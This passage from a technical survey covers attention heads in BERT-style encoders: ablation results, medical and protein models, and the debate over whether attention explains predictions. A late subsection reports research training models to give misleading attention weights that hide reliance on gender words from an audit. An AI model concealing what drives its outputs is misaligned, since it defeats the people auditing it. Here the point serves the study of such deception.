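They tested base and large versions of BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. In each case, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. Across six tasks, the average relative loss was 8%. Replacing only half of the heads usually made little difference. The results for RoBERTa-base show how much the loss varied (the scores are accuracy, F1 or a correlation, depending on the task):

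| Task | Normal attention | Average weights | Each token takes only from itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Is the review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Are the sentences paraphrases? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Which words are names? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

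Finding names depends heavily on context, since the score falls to 0.55 when tokens cannot exchange information, but fixed proportions provide nearly all the context it needs. The score for judging grammar falls by a third with average weights, which suggests that this task needs attention that responds to the words. The small loss for paraphrases is not very informative, because some of the altered models scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

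Hassid and colleagues also found that the better encoders lost more performance without input-dependent attention, which may be part of what makes them better. Performance fell more on hidden-word prediction than on the other tasks. For the models trained on it, the average penalty rose from around 2 to between 3 and 3.5. The researchers think this is because those models specialise in that task, since the penalty rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, an encoder trained with a different method.

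### What a small loss proves

Suppose two heads both bring "no" into the vector for "effusion", and either one is enough for the model to recognise that the finding is absent. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the model wrong. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model uses both. This kind of backup would explain why Michel and colleagues could remove most heads individually but not together.

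With further training, the remaining heads can take on functions of those removed. As Voita and colleagues removed heads, some that had mainly passed on information from neighbouring tokens began to track grammatical relations as well. The loss of 0.15 BLEU therefore shows that an encoder with ten heads can work nearly as well after further training, but the other 38 may still have contributed before they were removed. The extra heads may also help a model to learn. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads throughout the translation model, their smallest version scored 28.90 BLEU, while a model trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer scored 28.41.

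An average can also hide a large loss on rare cases. If 5% of sentences contain a difficult negation and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only two points. None of these studies separately reports how removing heads affects accuracy on negated sentences, which could be the effect that matters most in medicine.

A small loss shows that the model can perform about as well on that test without the original weights. This is good evidence that a particular head isn't necessary for the model's overall accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about an individual prediction, because the unaltered model may still have relied on that head.

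### Newer tests

The experiments from 2019 to 2022 used encoders that are now old, and the most direct recent causal tests use generative models. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2, a small decoder from 2019, in which a verb usually gives most weight to its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced all four heads to put all the weight from "is" on "window". If these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject, the model should have preferred "dusty" to "amused" as the next word.

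They measured the preference on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (*p* − *p*_window) / (*p*_woman − *p*_window)

Here *p* is the probability of "amused" when the only choices are "amused" and "dusty". The other two terms are the probabilities of "amused", given the same choices, after "The window is" and "The woman is". A score of 1 means the model treats "woman" as the subject. The average score across the sentences was 0.94 in the original model and 0.72 after the change, so the changed model still favoured the true subject.

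Timkey and Linzen also redirected randomly chosen sets of four heads. On the word-pair score, the random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12% of simulations, so the difference was not significant at their 5% level. On a measure that used every possible next word, the random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations, so the difference was significant. They suggest that information about the subject is also available elsewhere in the network, or that the subject heads mattered more earlier in training. The study used only 48 sentences, all with the same structure.

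A random head is an imperfect comparison because it may come from a layer that matters more or less to the prediction. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) instead compares each head that seems to distinguish word senses with a head from the same layer that does so less well. It also sets a head's query and key matrices to zero, which makes all its attention weights equal but leaves its values intact.

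*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) also found that when models had to transform a sentence's grammatical structure, several heads contributed to the correct next word and none was indispensable. Feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

### Measuring complexity from attention

Attention weights can be useful measurements even if they do not explain predictions. Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026), in *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, use them to estimate how complex a sentence's meaning is. Their score comes from an unmodified BERT-base and rises when tokens attend more to [CLS] and less to themselves, and when heads have less similar patterns. They tuned the score's ten settings to separate sentences by Hegel and Kant from simple stories.

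The main test compared sentences from technical Wikipedia articles with sentences from children's stories. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the technical sentence gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50%:

| Measure | Word length controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| SCAPE-T | 78.5% | 85.1% |
| Ratings of word difficulty | 65.8% | 94.3% |
| Flesch–Kincaid readability formula | 59.5% | 93.1% |

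Technical articles use longer words, which readability formulas detect easily. SCAPE-T outperformed these formulas only when the two groups had similar word lengths. This is some evidence that attention reflects more than word length, but not that it reflects meaning. Technical and children's sentences also differ in topic, style and how well BERT's training covered their words. This coverage clearly matters, since sentences from the French children's book *Le Petit Prince* scored higher than sentences by German philosophers in English translation in 78% of pairs. The reported margin of error, 76.1% to 80.4%, is probably too narrow because it treats 10,000 pairs as independent, although they come from only 100 sentences in each group.

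The weight on [CLS] contributes most to the score. Without it, accuracy on the philosophy and story sentences fell from 88.8% to 57.4%. Khovansky and Mukhanov interpret this weight as a sign of meaning that emerges only from the whole sentence, because [CLS] collects information about the sentence. But the weights that other tokens give [CLS] do not control what it collects, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS] can contribute little even when it receives large weights. The score may therefore work for a different reason than they propose. Khovansky and Mukhanov describe the score as a diagnostic measure, not a causal explanation of the model's behavior, and recommend using it to compare groups of texts rather than to judge individual ones.

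## Medical meaning in an encoder's vectors and attention heads

An encoder's contextual vectors can hold medical information that no single attention head shows, so researchers test vectors and heads separately. They usually test vectors by freezing the encoder and training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a vector, such as whether a word is a drug name. They test heads by checking whether the largest attention weights connect words that are medically related.

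### What probes find in the vectors

In *Probing Biomedical Embeddings from Language Models*, Jin, Cohen and colleagues (2019) probed BERT, BioBERT, ELMo and BioELMo, a version of the recurrent model ELMo that they trained on 10 million PubMed abstracts. One probe marked gene names in research sentences. It scored each token from that token's vector alone, so it could use context only if the vector already encoded it.

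The other probe used MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence comes from a clinical note and a clinician wrote the second. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For every pair of tokens, one from each sentence, the probe computed several match scores. It kept only the highest value of each score and predicted the answer from those. It could therefore use a link between two words, such as "antibiotics" and "infection", but it could not combine words in any other way.

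| Frozen vectors | Gene names (F1) | MedNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained on medical text | 78.5 | 71.1% |
| ELMo | 82.9 | 69.6% |
| BERT | 84.9 | 67.6% |
| BioELMo | 88.4 | 75.5% |
| BioBERT | 88.2 | 70.1% |

Medical training clearly helped with gene names. On MedNLI, however, BioBERT did slightly worse than word2vec, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BioBERT had encoded the two sentences separately. Encoding them together, which lets self-attention mix information between them, raised its accuracy to 73.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 81.7%. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that an encoder lacks the information, because the vectors may hold it in a form that a simple probe cannot use. However, fine-tuning may also add information that was missing.

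Jin and colleagues also studied 124 mentions of the abbreviation "ER" in 20,000 PubMed abstracts. Of these, 70 meant endoplasmic reticulum (a structure inside cells), 47 estrogen receptor and 4 emergency room. In a two-dimensional plot, BioBERT's vectors formed two main clusters, one for each of the two common senses, while BERT's were scattered. General ELMo mostly separated mentions inside parentheses from those outside. Since "ER" is the same word each time, this is good evidence that BioBERT uses context to represent the sense in its vectors. But the researchers judged the clusters by eye, and four mentions are too few to show how BioBERT represents "emergency room", a sense that might well appear in hospital notes.

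The results for relations between terms were weaker. Jin and colleagues chose 78 word pairs from MedNLI that strongly suggested the right answer, such as a disease and its symptom, and checked whether pairs with the same kind of relation had similar match scores. For disease–drug pairs in BioBERT, only 17.9% of the nearest neighbours were also disease–drug pairs, compared with about 16% if neighbours were chosen at random from the other 77 pairs. Across all relations, the share of neighbours with the same relation was 42.1% for BioBERT, 42.5% for BERT, 49.5% for word2vec and 57.5% for BioELMo. The sample is small, with only 13 disease–drug pairs, but these results provide no evidence that medical training improved how BioBERT's frozen vectors represent relations.

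### Entity types and medical facts

Wysocki, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers and the Representation of Biomedical Background Knowledge*, found a similar difference between types of term and facts about them. They took the names of drugs, diseases, genes and gene variants from CIViC, a database of how variants affect the response to cancer treatment, and put them into template sentences. They ran the sentences through BioBERT and BioMegatron, another encoder trained on PubMed, and trained probes to identify each name's type.

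A probe with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so Wysocki and colleagues also trained control probes on random labels:

selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels

Selectivity was above zero, which suggests that the probes used information in the vectors. The vectors also formed clusters by type. In BioBERT, the most common type made up 94% of a cluster on average, compared with 88% in general BERT. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to recognise true pairs of terms, this figure fell from 94% to 73% in BioBERT and from 91% to 76% in BioMegatron. Fine-tuning can therefore make a medical distinction less prominent in the vectors if the new task does not depend on it.

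The templates make these results hard to interpret. In "[drug] is associated with [gene]", the drug always comes first, and a longer template gives all four types fixed places, so a probe could partly identify a type from position information in the vector. Random labels do not rule this out, because position does not predict them.

The fine-tuned models had learned few of the facts. Wysocki and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a true pair above a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. For drugs and genes, BioBERT scored 0.74, but a simple baseline using only which names appeared together in the training data scored 0.71. BioBERT's score fell to 0.54 on a test set without names that occurred almost only in true pairs or only in false ones. The model had largely learned which drugs tend to appear in true pairs. When a drug had 15 true pairs in the training data, the error was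 below 0.1 on new true pairs and above 0.7 on false ones.

The models did better at predicting whether a variant makes a cancer sensitive or resistant to a drug. On the balanced test set, BioBERT scored 0.81 and BioMegatron 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the baseline. For this task the models also received the gene and the disease, which gave them more information than a pair of names.

### ClinicalBERT and BERT on clinical inference

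MacLean and Wong fine-tuned BERT and ClinicalBERT on MedNLI. ClinicalBERT was right on 80.2% of the 1,422 test pairs and BERT on 77.2%. This three-point difference is smaller than the five-point difference Alsentzer and colleagues reported.

The two models gave the same answer on 81.4% of the pairs, so they disagreed on about 264. ClinicalBERT had 42 more correct answers overall. If one of the models was right each time they disagreed, ClinicalBERT was right on about 153 of these pairs and BERT on about 111. Training on clinical notes may therefore have led the model to get many pairs wrong that BERT got right, even though it corrected more of BERT's errors. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because two versions of the same model trained from different seeds can also disagree. MacLean and Wong did not measure how often they do.

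They examined 12 pairs that at least one model got wrong. One pair combined a note that a doctor had stopped the patient's atenolol with a claim that the patient was still on a beta blocker. ClinicalBERT detected the contradiction, but BERT did not connect the two sentences. This fits the idea that clinical training teaches vocabulary, in this case that atenolol is a beta blocker.

Both models failed when they had to interpret a quantity. They inferred that a patient had angina from a note describing heart failure with an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) above 70%. MacLean and Wong suggest that a model would need many examples with different values to learn what such numbers imply. ClinicalBERT also inferred from "afebrile" that the patient had a raised temperature. The negation in that word is a prefix, so a model that relies on words like "no" and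 "not" would miss it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error is. The comparison also doesn't show which attention heads, if any, were responsible.

### Attention heads in Italian CT reports

*On the Behaviour of BERT's Attention for the Classification of Medical Reports* (Putelli, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of individual heads in a medical encoder. The researchers further trained an Italian BERT-base model on 10,000 chest CT reports from a hospital in Brescia, then fine-tuned it on 5,752 labelled reports. The model distinguished first exams from follow-ups with 96.1% accuracy, and suspicious results from negative ones with 87.4% accuracy. Its accuracy was 73.6% in classifying a lesion as a tumour or as uncertain in nature, a question on which the doctors often disagreed.

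To sort the 144 heads, the researchers compared each token's attention weights with simple patterns. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 1 for sets with no overlap:

JSD(*a*, *b*) = ½ Σ *a*ᵢ log₂(*a*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *b*ᵢ log₂(*b*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the average of *a* and *b*. The first pattern puts all the weight on [SEP]. A token with 80% of its weight on [SEP] has a divergence of 0.11 from this pattern, and one with 10% has a divergence of 0.76. Putelli and colleagues treated a token as active if its divergence was above 0.5, which by this formula means that less than about 29% of the token's weight is on [SEP]. They called a head "mixed" if half or fewer of its tokens were active.

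They compared the remaining heads with a pattern of equal weights. They called heads close to this pattern "broadcast" heads and those far from it "offset" heads, which mostly attend to a neighbouring token. The heads in between were either "local", with most weight on other words in the same sentence, or "not local", with most weight on the token itself or on similar words anywhere in the report. The paper separates these last two groups by their divergence from a pattern in which each token attends only to itself, but it states the rule backwards. By its formula, heads in which tokens attend to themselves should have low divergence, not high.

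Broadcast heads were most common in the first two layers, local heads in the middle and mixed heads at the end. The researchers then used a clustering program to find each token's largest weights, looked through the results for patterns, and guessed what some of the heads did. Finally, they marked up cases by hand to test these guesses. The table gives some of the results in English translation:

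| Layer and head | Link | Cases | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 12 | "lesions" to "not" | over 800 | 86.0% |
| 9, 8 | "not" to "lesions" | over 800 | 67.9% |
| 7, 4 | "nodules" to "bilateral" | 494 | 78.5% |
| 9, 6 | "local" to "recurrence" | 118 | 98.3% |
| 9, 6 | "pulmonary" to "artery" | 1,090 | 58.1% |
| 6, 10 | "texture" to "parenchyma" | 228 | 92.5% |
| 6, 10 | "artery" to "aorta" | 606 | 67.7% |
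| 6, 10 | "left" to "right" | 1,784 | 99.9% |

The link from "lesions" to "not" is the most useful for a clinical reader because it can add information about the negation to the vector for "lesions".

### How far the links support a medical reading

Putelli and colleagues chose these heads after inspecting the reports, but with hundreds of cases, a lucky choice of head is unlikely to explain a score of 86%. A more serious problem is that they did not compare the heads with a rule based on word order, such as "attend to the previous word", as Clark and colleagues did. If Italian radiologists usually write "non" just before "lesioni", a head could find most of the links from position alone. The head that linked "nodules" to "bilateral" may also rely on position, because in the paper's example it found two adjectives after the noun but missed "millimetric", which came before it.

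The negation test also covered only cases in which "not" applied to "lesions". A head that linked every mention of "lesions" to any "not" in the report would do well on this test, even if it often linked a lesion that was present to the negation of something else. Measuring such errors would require reports that contain both negated and non-negated mentions of lesions. Putelli and colleagues avoid calling the two heads negation detectors because the heads link to adjectives and other words when a sentence has no negation. They also point out that "no" is the first piece of "noduli" (nodules), so a search for links to "no" could count a finding as a negation.

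The near-perfect link from "left" to "right" shows something different. Head 10 in layer 6 usually connects a word with other mentions of the same word or, if there are none, with words on the same topic. In "nodule in the left lung, right lung clear", a large weight from "left" to "right" reflects that both words describe sides of the body. It doesn't show which side has the nodule. For that, the model has to connect "left" with "nodule" and keep "right" separate. The percentages for this head also leave out cases in which it linked a word to itself or to a close variant, so they don't describe all its behaviour. (The paper reports a link from "lesions" to "nodule" as well, but with a percentage that is impossible for the number of cases it lists.)

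Earlier work on scientific papers had found that the words receiving the most attention belonged to the vocabulary of the paper's subject. Putelli and colleagues also looked for this pattern in the CT reports but did not find it, perhaps because nearly all the reports use the same vocabulary.

Better-controlled evidence on negation comes from outside these reports. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes an experiment by Zhao and Bethard on negation scope (the words a negation applies to). Before fine-tuning, several BERT heads linked words in the scope to the negating word more accurately than a fixed-distance rule did. After fine-tuning on a negation task, the heads' average sensitivity to scope improved in every version of the model. These results make it more plausible that a medical encoder could have heads that track negation scope,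 but they don't show that the Italian heads do.

Neither study tested whether a prediction depends on these heads. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) came closer by removing heads from CheXagent, a model that matches chest X-rays with text, and measuring how this changed the model's handling of negated phrases. Only a few heads mattered in the original model. After one type of training on negation, the helpful heads were concentrated in the middle and later layers. After another type, the effect was spread over more heads, some of which seemed to interfere with negation. Training can therefore change which heads handle negation, so a head identified in one version of an encoder may not have the same role in the next.

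### Heat maps for medical inference

*UW-BHI at MEDIQA 2019* (Kearns, Lau and Thomas, 2019) includes heat maps of attention weights for MedNLI sentence pairs. In the model, ClinicalBERT only supplies the input vectors. A recurrent network processes each sentence's vectors, and a separate attention calculation compares its outputs for the two sentences. The maps show the weights from this calculation, which a reader could easily mistake for the self-attention weights of ClinicalBERT's own 144 heads.

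The same model reached 81.2% accuracy with ClinicalBERT vectors, 77.8% with vectors based on medical relations that a program had extracted from PubMed, and 65.2% with vectors for UMLS concepts. In one example, the first sentence was about a patient who took daily aspirin and denied using other NSAIDs, a class of painkillers. In the second, she regularly took Advil. The model with relation-based vectors linked "Advil" to "NSAIDs" and correctly predicted a contradiction.

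This link makes medical sense, but the example doesn't establish that it produced the prediction. In another pair, about whether a patient's family planned to visit, Kearns and colleagues report that all three models attended to "not", but the model with concept vectors got the answer wrong. They also warn that contradictions in MedNLI often repeat the first sentence's words and add a negation, a pattern a model could use without understanding the medical content. The maps come from a single training run for each input, and they acknowledge that another run could give somewhat different weights.

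### Attention between diagnosis codes

Some encoders read a patient's history as a sequence of diagnosis codes instead of text. BEHRT, introduced in 2020, learns to predict masked codes and then future diagnoses. Later models changed the design to cover longer histories or include the time between visits. Since each token is a whole diagnosis, researchers do not have to deal with word pieces or grammar. The papers on BEHRT and Med-BERT, a similar model from 2021, used a visualisation tool to show which diagnoses were linked by large attention weights, but only for a few selected examples.

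Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling, in *Evaluating Transformers Learning by Representing Self-Attention Weights as a Graph*, tested this more systematically in 2025. They used a version of BEHRT trained on French hospital records with 2,053 diagnosis codes. From two samples of 2,000 patients, they took the cases in which the model had correctly predicted a first record of childbirth (190 patients) or hypertension (514 patients). For each pair of codes, they averaged the weights over the heads in the last layer and took the median across patients. They selected the codes with the largest gradients and the codes linked to them. Two doctors then independently marked which of these diagnoses were related, and each doctor's links gave a separate score:

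score = (weight on links the doctor marked − weight on all other links) / total weight

A score of 1 means that all the weight is on links the doctor marked, and 0.25 means that 62.5% of it is.

For childbirth, the score was positive but no higher than 0.25 when the researchers included links with small weights. It reached 1 when they kept only links with weights above 0.13 or 0.15, depending on the doctor. For hypertension, the score fell as they raised the threshold, so the links with the largest weights matched the doctors' judgments least. The model still found a larger share of the hypertension cases than of the childbirth cases. Leygonie and colleagues suggest that the links for hypertension are harder to judge because many different histories can lead to it.

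The childbirth result is less impressive than its perfect score suggests. Raising the threshold removes links, so the score may be based on only a few. A weight of 0.13 is also not large in a short history, because equal weights across eight codes would be 0.125 each. The doctors could mark two diagnoses as related for many reasons, including how often hospitals record them, and the researchers did not report how well randomly chosen links would score. The researchers also used only the last layer, where each position already contains information from other codes. They plan to examine other layers and individual heads.

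### Attention in protein models

With proteins, researchers can compare attention weights with physical measurements instead of doctors' judgements. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) studied five transformers that process proteins as sequences of amino acids. The models were trained to predict amino acids from their context and received no information about a protein's three-dimensional shape.

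When a protein folds, amino acids far apart in its sequence can end up next to each other. Vig and colleagues counted two amino acids as in contact if they were at least six places apart in the sequence but within 8 angstroms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other in the folded protein. Only 1.3% of all pairs were in contact. Among pairs with an attention weight above 0.3, the share was 44.7% in the best head of a BERT-base model and 63.2% in the best head of a larger model. In another BERT-base head, 64% of the large weights went to places where cells chemically modify the protein, although these make up 0.8% of positions.

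These results have better controls than those for the Italian reports. Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and compared the models with versions that had shuffled attention weights. They also left out the weights on [SEP] and [CLS]. Attention weights can therefore reflect biological structure that nobody labelled during training.

They also probed the BERT-base model's vectors and found that information about contacts built up gradually over many layers, but appeared in the attention weights mainly in the last one or two. Looking only at attention in the middle layers would therefore have underestimated how much information about contacts the vectors already contained. Vig and colleagues describe their analysis of the weights as "purely associative", since they did not test whether the heads affected the model's output.

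### Diagnosis-related heads in generative models

More recent work has looked in generative models for heads that attend to diagnostic evidence. In *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used clinical guidelines to mark the evidence for appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis in hospital records, then counted how often each head gave its largest weight to that evidence as the model wrote its diagnosis. They then fine-tuned the models with an extra term in the training loss that rewarded the heads that did this most often for attending to the evidence.

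Accuracy improved, but mostly for other reasons:

| Training | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without marked evidence | 91.6% | 82.2% |
| With marked evidence, no attention term | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| With marked evidence and attention term | 95.4% | 90.9% |

The attention term added only about one point in each model. With it, Qwen2.5 recognised 97% of pancreatitis cases, up from 84%, but 90% of cholecystitis cases, down from 94%. The fine-tuned models also gave more attention to the marked evidence, but the attention term rewarded this, so it is not independent evidence that they reason more like doctors.

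Li and colleagues state that their head scores are not meant to show that a head causes correct diagnoses. When they applied the attention term to heads grouped by layer instead of the selected ones, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 73.9%. The choice of heads matters for this kind of training, but the original model may have relied on other heads for its diagnoses.

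## The dispute over attention as an explanation of predictions

An attention head can link "lesions" to "not", as a doctor would, and still have no effect on a prediction. Most early experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions used models much simpler than BERT, with pooling attention on top of a recurrent network. The network was usually a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory), which reads text in both directions and, like a transformer encoder, mixes information from surrounding words into each vector.

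### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights have two properties they expected of a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this with two other rankings. One used a gradient-based score, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The other used a leave-one-out score, which is the change in the prediction when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*:

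*τ* = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A *τ* of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of the pairs in the same order, where unrelated rankings would average 50%. The table gives averages for some of their tasks, with a range where the classes differed:

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, no recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
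| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball? | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news? | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The model in the last column processes each word separately before pooling. Its weights agree much better with the gradients, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network. Each BiLSTM vector can contain information from the whole text, but a heat map labels it with only one word.

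Noise may also have lowered the correlations. Most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking by importance is largely noise, and *τ* counts a pair of unimportant words as much as any other. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Noise should have lowered that agreement too. They also say that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

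The second test replaced the model's own weights with counterfactual ones and kept everything else the same. Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for answering questions). For many texts, they found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and an alternative highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with both sets of weights. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.006.

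This can happen, for example, in a model with two classes. The output layer turns each word's vector into one number, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of those numbers. If the network has spread the information from "waste" so widely that four vectors have the numbers −4.5, −4.6, −4.6 and −4.7, any set of attention weights gives an average between −4.7 and −4.5, and a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. The weights can also vary without changing the probability much when the prediction is confident. A probability of 0.995 corresponds to an average of 5.3, and any average above 4.2 gives a probability within 0.01 of that.

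Predictions were more sensitive when a few words strongly indicated the answer, as in one of the tasks with hospital notes.

### Removing weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. For example, removing the first of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the combined vector would shrink to a size that the output layer had never received in training.

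Their models classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, choosing among five or ten classes. Some models combined words into sentence vectors and then sentences into one document vector, and for these the researchers tested only the weights on sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged in about 86% to 91% of texts, even though most texts had ten or fewer sentences. The weights were still somewhat informative. On the topic task, in 8.7% of texts, removing the top sentence changed the class but removing a random other sentence did not, while the reverse happened in 1.3%.

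An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence, because several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic. Serrano and Smith's next test deals better with this problem because it removes items one after another until the predicted class changes. They compared several orders of removal. If another order changes the class with fewer removals than going from highest to lowest attention weight, then ranking by attention weight does not place the most important items first.

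Ordering items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually worked better than ordering them by the weights. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order worked better in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Its advantage came from ranking better groups of items at the top, but in 14 of the 24 models, removing only the top item by attention changed more decisions than removing only the top item by gradient.

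Models without an encoder needed far fewer removals, and for these models, attention worked about as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights are more informative when each vector represents only its own word.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion from counterfactual weights. A model learns its attention component together with its other parts, so replacing the attention weights breaks a connection that training created. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce them.

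Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers "an explanation", not "the explanation". If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", an attention map that highlights either word could be correct, and one map doesn't make the other false. This is a good defence of attention as a plausible explanation, but a weaker defence of it as a faithful one. A weight of 0.9 on "waste" suggests that the other words mattered little, which is misleading if moving the weight elsewhere would not have changed the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights should worry anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction.

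They propose four tests, which they ran on BiLSTMs. The first replaces learned attention weights with equal ones during training. This lowered F1 by only 0.004 and 0.008 on the two news tasks. They discarded both tasks because a model that does not need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything. One of the two was telling hockey from baseball, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations. On the other tasks, F1 fell by 0.009 for single sentences, by 0.023 for full film reviews, and by more for hospital notes.

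The second test trains the same model with eight random seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary from seed to seed. For single sentences, they hardly changed. Where the weights do vary a lot, very different counterfactual weights are less surprising.

In the third test, a simple network processes each word separately and takes its attention weights from another model. If those weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trains a complete BiLSTM, called an adversary, to copy the original model's predictions with different attention weights:

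loss = difference in predictions − *λ* × difference in weights

A larger *λ* pushes the weights further apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's counterfactual weights, these come from one trained model that has to work for every text. The table shows how well the simple network did with each set of weights, including the adversary's:

| Source of the weights | F1, single sentences | F1, full reviews |
|---|---|---|
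| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's weights were the most useful, so the weights from ordinary training were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful than equal weights.

But the adversary remained accurate. On full reviews, one version had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' weights was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). A BiLSTM can therefore predict well while giving high weights to uninformative words, so researchers have to test the weights separately from accuracy.

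Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found some further support for using attention to explain predictions. They grouped vectors by the rank of their attention weight and estimated each group's mutual information with the output, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the prediction. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, vectors with larger weights consistently tended to be more informative. The ranking was unreliable when weights were close together. Scaled dot-product attention, the type BERT uses, generally did worse, but they did not test transformers.

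This is compatible with Serrano and Smith's results, because a vector can be highly informative and still redundant if others contain the same information. Mutual information is also an average over many texts, so it is weak evidence of which vectors determined a particular prediction.

### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues trained models to produce misleading attention weights. One task was to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. The researchers kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made words that reveal gender a strong clue to profession. They labeled these words "impermissible" and trained the models to give less attention to them. The models still relied on the words for their predictions.

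Other evidence suggests that the gender words were useful. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) describes a method for finding words that classifiers use as shortcuts. On the same task, six of the method's ten top-ranked words were on the list of 12 impermissible words, and nine of the 12 were in its top 50.

When a model mixes context into its vectors, its attention weights can easily hide its use of a clue such as a gendered pronoun. In "she operates on hearts", the network can copy information from "she" into the vector for "operates". Attention can then give "she" a weight near 0 and still pass on the information about gender through "operates".

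Pruthi and colleagues had to add a special training objective to get this result, so it is not evidence that ordinary models give little attention to words they rely on. But it does limit what attention heat maps can prove in an audit. If a hospital bought a model whose heat maps gave no weight to words about ethnicity, the hospital could not conclude that the model ignored ethnicity.

### Measuring the input instead

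Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that much of the dispute is unnecessary. Researchers usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the explanation is usually for a developer, for whom faithfulness matters more than plausibility. Methods that measure the importance of input words address this question directly. They typically account for the whole path from the input to the prediction, while attention weights describe one point along it. Bastings and Filippova add that researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, and ask why they don't use the gradients instead.

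The methods they recommend do not all measure the same thing. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, while multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much that input contributed to the output. Suppose a model computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, where *x*₁ is 0.1 and *x*₂ is 2. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the model is more sensitive to *x*₁, but *x*₂ contributed more because the products are 0.3 and 2.

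Gradients can also be close to 0 for an input that clearly matters. Take a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2, the gradient is 0, and so is its product with *x*. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline *b* to the input:

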